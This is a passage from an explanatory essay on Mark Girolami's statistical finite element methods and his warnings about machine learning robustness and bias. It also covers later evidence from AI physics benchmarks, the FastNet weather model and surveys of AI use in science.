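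The mismatch d adds another possible explanation. Girolami and his colleagues acknowledge that the data alone may not be enough to distinguish it from sensor noise, and they recommend using prior knowledge of the likely size of each. Duffin and colleagues avoided part of the problem by assuming they knew the coefficients of their equation. Glyn-Davies, Duffin and colleagues later removed this assumption in *Statistical finite elements via interacting particle Langevin dynamics* (2025) by estimating the equation's parameters together with its solution. However, no algorithm can separate two causes that have the same effect on the readings.

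An independent comparison shows how much data the method can need. In *The Bayesian Finite Element Method in Inverse Problems* (2025), Poot, Rocha and colleagues compared statFEM with two other methods, one of them their own, on errors caused by using too few elements. In one test, they tried to infer two stiffnesses from a single simulated measurement. StatFEM has three more unknowns (ρ, σ_d and ℓ_d), and its estimates did not converge as the elements got smaller. In another test, they looked for a hidden hole in a beam with 24 sensors around its edge. With large elements, ordinary FEM gave the wrong position with high confidence. StatFEM came closer, but the true position was still outside the range it gave.

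The paper's own method did best in both tests. Developers of statFEM usually assume that errors from large elements are negligible, so the comparison tested it outside the conditions it was designed for. Still, the first failure would affect any user, because one measurement can't determine five unknowns.

### Beyond the data

The correction d shrinks with distance from the sensors. In the test with 33 sensors, Girolami and colleagues estimated ℓ_d at about 7% of the object's length, so a reading would give almost no information about the mismatch a quarter of the length away. The physical equation carries information further, but only to the extent that the equation is right. *Exploring Model Misspecification in Statistical Finite Elements via Shallow Water Equations* (2023) describes the method as a "physics-based interpolator", which seems fair because it is good at filling gaps between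 readings. But a correction learned from ordinary trains may not hold for a much heavier one that makes the supports slip.

Some researchers are trying to go further by combining a Gaussian process for the missing physics with a trained model. *Machine learning assisted state prediction of misspecified linear dynamical system* (2026) reports that this substantially reduced errors under loads new to the system, for five kinds of fault, including wrong supports and local damage. The results are encouraging, though real structures can have faults that no test has included.

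The normal distribution is another weak point. It is exact when the equation is linear and only the load is uncertain, but not when the stiffness is uncertain. A cable that should sag 10 millimetres sags 8.3 if its tension is 20% too high and 12.5 if it is 20% too low, so the errors are lopsided. Girolami and his colleagues use an approximation that works only when the uncertainty in stiffness is fairly small. Their usual covariance rule also assumes very smooth errors. Forskning.fi's *Inference and approximation under misspecification*, the summary of a Finnish research project that runs until 2029, warns that such models can become overconfident when the truth is rougher than they assume.

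### Making it faster

With 300,000 unknowns, the full covariance matrix has 90 billion entries and takes up about 720 gigabytes. Because sensors are few, engineers can avoid inverting a matrix this large by rearranging the formulas so that the largest one they invert has only one row and column per reading. *Stochastic PDE representation of random fields for large-scale Gaussian process regression* (2023) instead uses matrices that are mostly zeros. In *State estimation in spatiotemporal chaos via low-rank StatFEM*, Claassen, Stemler and colleagues keep only the most important patterns of error, which lets them apply the method to a chaotic system.

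Another option is a surrogate model, a fast approximation that replaces a slow solver. In *Probabilistic Super-Resolution for High-Fidelity Physical System Simulations with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), Zhang, Duffin, Girolami and colleagues solve a problem on a coarse grid and use a neural network with the statFEM prior to fill in the detail. On a grid of 320 by 320 points, this took 0.23 seconds, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary solver. But they tested accuracy on a grid of 160 by 160, where their method took about twice as long as the solver and its average error was only 5% lower than simple interpolation's. The method may be worthwhile on much larger problems, which the paper doesn't include.

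Other surrogates are far faster. In *Latent Inversion of Material Coefficients from Boundary Data via Finite Tests* (2026), a trained network took about 4 milliseconds for a calculation that took 439 milliseconds with finite elements. That speed could be very useful for a digital twin that has to run a model thousands of times, although the network first needs training on thousands of examples.

A surrogate also adds its own error. *Domain-Decomposition Neural Surrogates for Scalable Decentralized Ensemble Kalman Filter Based Parameter Identification* (2026) divides the total error into the error from using finite elements and the error from imitating them with a network. The second can be hard to notice when the physical model is wrong. *BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that when simulated and real data differ greatly, a network trained on simulations to estimate unknown quantities may estimate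 something other than what its makers intended. A slower sampling method that has run properly at least gives the correct answer for the assumed model. Engineers who use such a network therefore need to check both the equations and the network against real measurements.

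## The limits he names in learned models and how later evidence bears on them

Girolami gave his clearest warnings about machine learning in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT was released. Xandra had asked him which risks businesses, entrepreneurs and ordinary users should bear in mind.

He began by saying that scientists "like myself" are not entirely clear how their algorithms work, and therefore how they might fail, yet these tools were about to reach policy makers and governments. This inference is slightly too strong. Engineers can know every term of an equation and still miss a failure, as with the footbridge whose ends have locked. They can also measure how often a system fails without knowing how it works. But test results hold only for conditions like those tested, and it is hard to tell which new conditions will matter without some idea of how the system works.

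He then turned to bias, saying that developers had trained large language models on "a huge scrape of the global internet" and that nobody was quite sure what it contained. He wanted researchers to find the resulting biases and engineer them out, but gave no example. Coveney and Highfield (2025), in *AI Needs Physics More Than Physics Needs AI*, mention a well-known example from image recognition, which has worked less well for people from minority ethnic groups because lighter-skinned faces dominate the training sets.

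His remaining warning was that small changes in operating conditions can move a system from sensible answers to something "wildly weird" and potentially dangerous. Researchers call the ability to withstand such changes robustness.

### How a small change can flip an answer

Suppose a program looks for cracks in photographs of a bridge. Each photograph has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. The program multiplies each pixel's brightness by a learned weight, either +0.02 or −0.02, and adds the results. It reports a crack if the total is above zero. One photograph of a real crack scores +1.

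Now change every pixel by 0.01, which nobody would notice. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02. But if each pixel changes in the direction that lowers the score, the total falls by

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2

and the score drops to −1. The program no longer reports the crack. A test with random noise would have given the engineers false confidence, because the harmful pattern moves the score a hundred times as far. A new camera or different light would usually fall somewhere between the two cases. Modern neural networks are much more complicated than this weighted sum, but they can have the same weakness.

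Systems can also fail in the opposite way, by ignoring a change that should alter their answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave physics problems to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and, in some of the tests, search the web. One problem closely resembled a published calculation but had four dimensions instead of five. Two of the weaker agents, based on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. A much stronger agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, made a similar mistake on another problem. It took its starting data from a related paper, although the question specified different data. It didn't make this mistake when it had no web access. Few people would have predicted this failure, but the study ran each test only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

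### The comparison with aviation

Girolami compared AI with early flight. Engineers built aircraft before they understood all the details of why planes stay up, and he said that "by and large, we still don't know fully". People fly safely anyway because the industry learned serious lessons from crashes. He hoped AI developers would not have to learn from disasters in the same way.

He understates what engineers know about flight, since the equations of airflow predict a wing's lift very well. But his main point doesn't depend on this. Partial understanding can be enough for safe use if people test thoroughly and act on what they learn. AI failures may be harder to learn from, though. An aircraft crash is obvious and leaves wreckage that investigators can study, while a biased answer or a slightly wrong forecast may go unnoticed for years.

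His remedies were research on robustness, a better understanding of bias in data, and human involvement. He thought ChatGPT was so good because people had helped to tune it. He also wanted companies to reduce risks when both designing and deploying a system, and scientists to work closely with government. These are sensible aims, but he didn't say what evidence should be enough to put a system into service, which a regulator would have to decide.

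He had taken a similar line on ethics in the interview with Tomkins, saying that ethical considerations must keep in "lockstep" with the technical work and can't be a box to tick before deployment. His example was the printed footbridge in Amsterdam. Engineers might want to film how people use it, but pedestrians may not want cameras on them, and somebody has to decide who owns the data. It makes sense to settle this early, because a team can't undo the intrusion once it has recorded people. He was more relaxed about regulation, and said it was "amazing" how rules are put in place once human safety and business opportunity come together. The history of flight gives less reason for confidence, since by his own account many of its lessons came after people had died.

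### "The machines that we work with don't think"

Girolami made this remark when Xandra brought up Alan Turing's idea of machines that think. He added that "we don't have intelligent machines", only very powerful computers. He later described systems such as ChatGPT as essentially big statistical models.

This is a claim about what the systems are. It may be true, but he didn't say what he meant by thinking, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against it. Turing avoided the problem in 1950 by proposing a test of what a machine could do. Girolami's remark doesn't imply any limit on what AI systems can do, and in the same interview he expected AI to speed up discovery. But a listener could easily infer such a limit, and would then have been badly surprised by the results of 2026.

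Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run its own programs, answered 49 of 50 correctly, at an average cost of under three dollars. Without web access, it answered 46 correctly. No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve.

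The organisers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. This complicates Girolami's hope that human involvement will make AI safer. People are still needed, but when an expert disagrees with the machine on calculations of this kind, the expert may well be wrong.

The test covers only part of a physicist's work. Its problems extend existing results with known techniques, and the organisers marked only the final answers. A wrong argument can produce a right number, just as a bridge model with a wrongly fitted stiffness can predict the right sag for one load. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 problems on reproducing and extending published theory, was designed with this in mind. The remaining failures on it include missing arguments and mistakes in theoretical structure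 as well as faulty algebra. Chandra and colleagues add, from experience rather than measurement, that agents choose problems poorly and rarely switch to a better question when stuck.

By late 2026 the best systems could do specialised calculations about as well as the leading experts. Whether this counts as thinking depends on the definition, but an engineer deciding whether to use such a system would learn more from its record on similar problems.

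### Open data and reproducible results

A study is reproducible if others can obtain its results again from its data and code. In the 2020 editorial that opened *Data-Centric Engineering*, Girolami placed the journal within a movement towards "more transparent and reproducible research". The journal encourages authors to share data, code and other materials, while accepting that "this is not always possible". Every article must state whether and how readers can get these materials, and articles that link to open data or materials carry a badge.

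The policy ensures that readers know whether the data are available, but they may still be unable to repeat the work, because an author can comply by stating that the data are confidential. That exception matters a great deal in engineering, where much of the data belongs to companies and infrastructure owners. A stricter rule would let readers check more papers, but it would probably also keep some useful industrial studies out of the journal.

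Complete openness does not expose every error, because anyone who reruns code that uses the wrong equation will get the same wrong answer. The specialists' errors in the physics test were found because Astra had worked out the answers independently, which is a stronger check than repeating the original calculation.

Studies of commercial AI systems can also be hard to reproduce. Chandra and colleagues published their test problems and configuration so that others can rerun the tests. But the same model can give different answers on different runs, and its owner may change or withdraw it. Future models may also have been trained on the solutions. Models that people can download are easier to check. One example is a version of the weather model FastNet, which its developers released under an open licence, according to the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute's *Model Card for FastNet-global*.

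### Weather forecasts with and without physics

Weather is a good test of the case for physical models, because forecasters have both very good equations and decades of data. The Turing Institute developed FastNet with the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, while Girolami was the institute's chief scientist. He is not one of its authors, but they thank him for his support.

*Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (Daub, Dunstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts its state six hours later, without solving the equations of air flow. Each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, up to ten days ahead.

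FastNet's forecasts for 2022, a year left out of its training, had smaller errors than those of the Met Office's physics-based Global Model for nearly all the quantities compared, up to seven days ahead. The main exception was a measure of pressure patterns about five kilometres up, which the Global Model predicted more accurately for the first four days.

The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers scored each model against a different estimate of past weather. They scored FastNet against ERA5, which also supplied its starting conditions. ERA5 draws on observations made after the moment it describes, which a live forecaster would not have. Daub and colleagues accept that FastNet needs further testing on live forecasts. The Met Office's later account, *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts*, describes FastNet's accuracy more modestly,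 as comparable to the Global Model's and better on some measures.

ERA5 was also FastNet's training data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made ERA5 by combining observations with its own physical model, so FastNet learned from physics indirectly, even though it contains no equations of motion.

Scott Hosking of the Turing Institute discussed FastNet at a Royal Society conference in March 2026, and AIhub's *AI for Science* (2026) reports that the model has outperformed physics-based models in regions with little data, such as West Africa. The result is plausible because meteorologists designed most forecasting methods for places like Europe and the United States, where the atmosphere behaves differently, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI weather forecasting initiative to strengthen climate resilience in West Africa*. But AIhub gives no figures or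 scoring method. If the researchers used ERA5 as the truth, FastNet might score well partly by imitating ECMWF's model, because ERA5 depends more heavily on that model where measurements are few. Measurements from rain gauges and weather stations that weren't used to make ERA5 would provide a better test.

FastNet also had a weakness that physical knowledge helped to correct. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 40 units at either A or B, with equal chances. A forecast of 40 at A alone is perfect half the time and wrong at both places otherwise, so its average squared error, added over the two places, is

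½ × (40² + 40²) = 1,600

A forecast of 20 at both places always has a squared error of 20² + 20² = 800. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore tend to predict two weak storms, although only one strong storm can occur. *FastNet* (2025), which also used ERA5, changed the training objective so that the network keeps a realistic amount of energy at each scale. The Met Office found that this gave more realistic winds and storm cores for Hurricane Ian in 2022 and Storm Ciarán in 2023. Both storms came after the training period, but two is a small sample.

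FastNet is still being trialled and is not part of the official forecast. The Met Office's *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* describes physics-based models as fundamental to its work and says the aim is not to replace them completely.

### A stronger case for physics

Coveney, of University College London, and Highfield, of the Science Museum, criticise learned models more strongly than Girolami, who also faults engineers for trusting their equations too much. They argue that the numbers inside a learned model have no physical meaning and only fit inputs to outputs. Outside the conditions in the training data, there is no reason to expect the fit to hold, and nobody can tell which numbers to correct. A law such as the conservation of energy, by contrast, applies to a record hurricane as much as to a light breeze.

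One of Coveney and Highfield's examples is a model trained on the orbits of planets, which predicted orbits well but failed to apply Newton's mechanics when adapted to new tasks. They also say that AI weather models can't reproduce the "butterfly effect", in which tiny differences grow into large ones, or forecast events beyond anything in their training data. They propose "Big AI", which would build physical laws into learned models, but concede that it needs well-understood equations and may not work in fields such as economics.

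Later evidence has weakened part of this argument. In December 2025 they wrote that current AI systems fail to capture "even elementary scientific laws". That is hard to reconcile with a result from ten months later, when AI agents correctly answered 49 of 50 research-level physics questions. However, the agents got many of those answers by writing programs to solve physical equations. In that sense a learned system was using mechanistic models, so the result doesn't show that scientists can do without them.

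ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) provides more direct evidence from weather forecasting. It describes AI-DOP, a prototype that learns only from observations, such as satellite soundings and readings from weather stations, balloons and aircraft, without using ERA5 for training. It forecasts from the latest 30 hours of observations rather than from a physical model's estimate of the present weather. In earlier experiments it produced skilful forecasts several days ahead. It now runs daily on live data, which also tests its robustness because observations arrive late, with gaps or with errors. If it continues to do well, it will show that physics is useful for training weather models but not necessary.

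Mechanistic models can also fail in new conditions. *AI for Science* (Berens, Cranmer and colleagues, 2023) discusses how landscapes respond to climate change. In extreme heat, the pores in plants' leaves open and close differently, so a mechanistic model based on normal behaviour may go wrong, as a statistical one may. Berens and colleagues favour hybrid models, in which known equations describe the physics and machine learning fills in the biology.

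Coveney and Highfield remain persuasive on unprecedented events and on uncertainty. The first version of FastNet gives a single forecast with no uncertainty range, which falls short of what Girolami asks of any prediction. ai@cam's *How AI is Changing the Practice of Science* (2025), a report of a Cambridge workshop, argues that larger models alone won't solve this. It also suggests a less demanding use for physics, which is to check results, since a forecast that violates the conservation of energy is probably unreliable however it was produced.

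### More ideas than scientists can test

Checking has become a problem in its own right. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), and many wanted better ways to verify what AI produces. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

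These are scientists' own estimates, and most of the researchers behind the survey work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell AI. If anything, this interest makes the finding about backlogs more credible, because it flatters the companies' products less than the hours saved do. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policy makers and research funders.

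Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests. That figure includes requests for clarification and revision, so it doesn't show how often users looked for errors. They may also have checked other answers without mentioning it in the chat.

The survey supports Girolami's expectation that AI would speed up research. It also shows a practical consequence of his warning about unknown failures, since somebody has to spend time looking for them. The time needed depends on the field. A physicist can often check a calculation within hours by solving the problem another way, but an engineer checking a prediction of how a bridge will age may have to wait decades, or build and load a test specimen. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*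 that AI has so far been less help with physical work of that kind.
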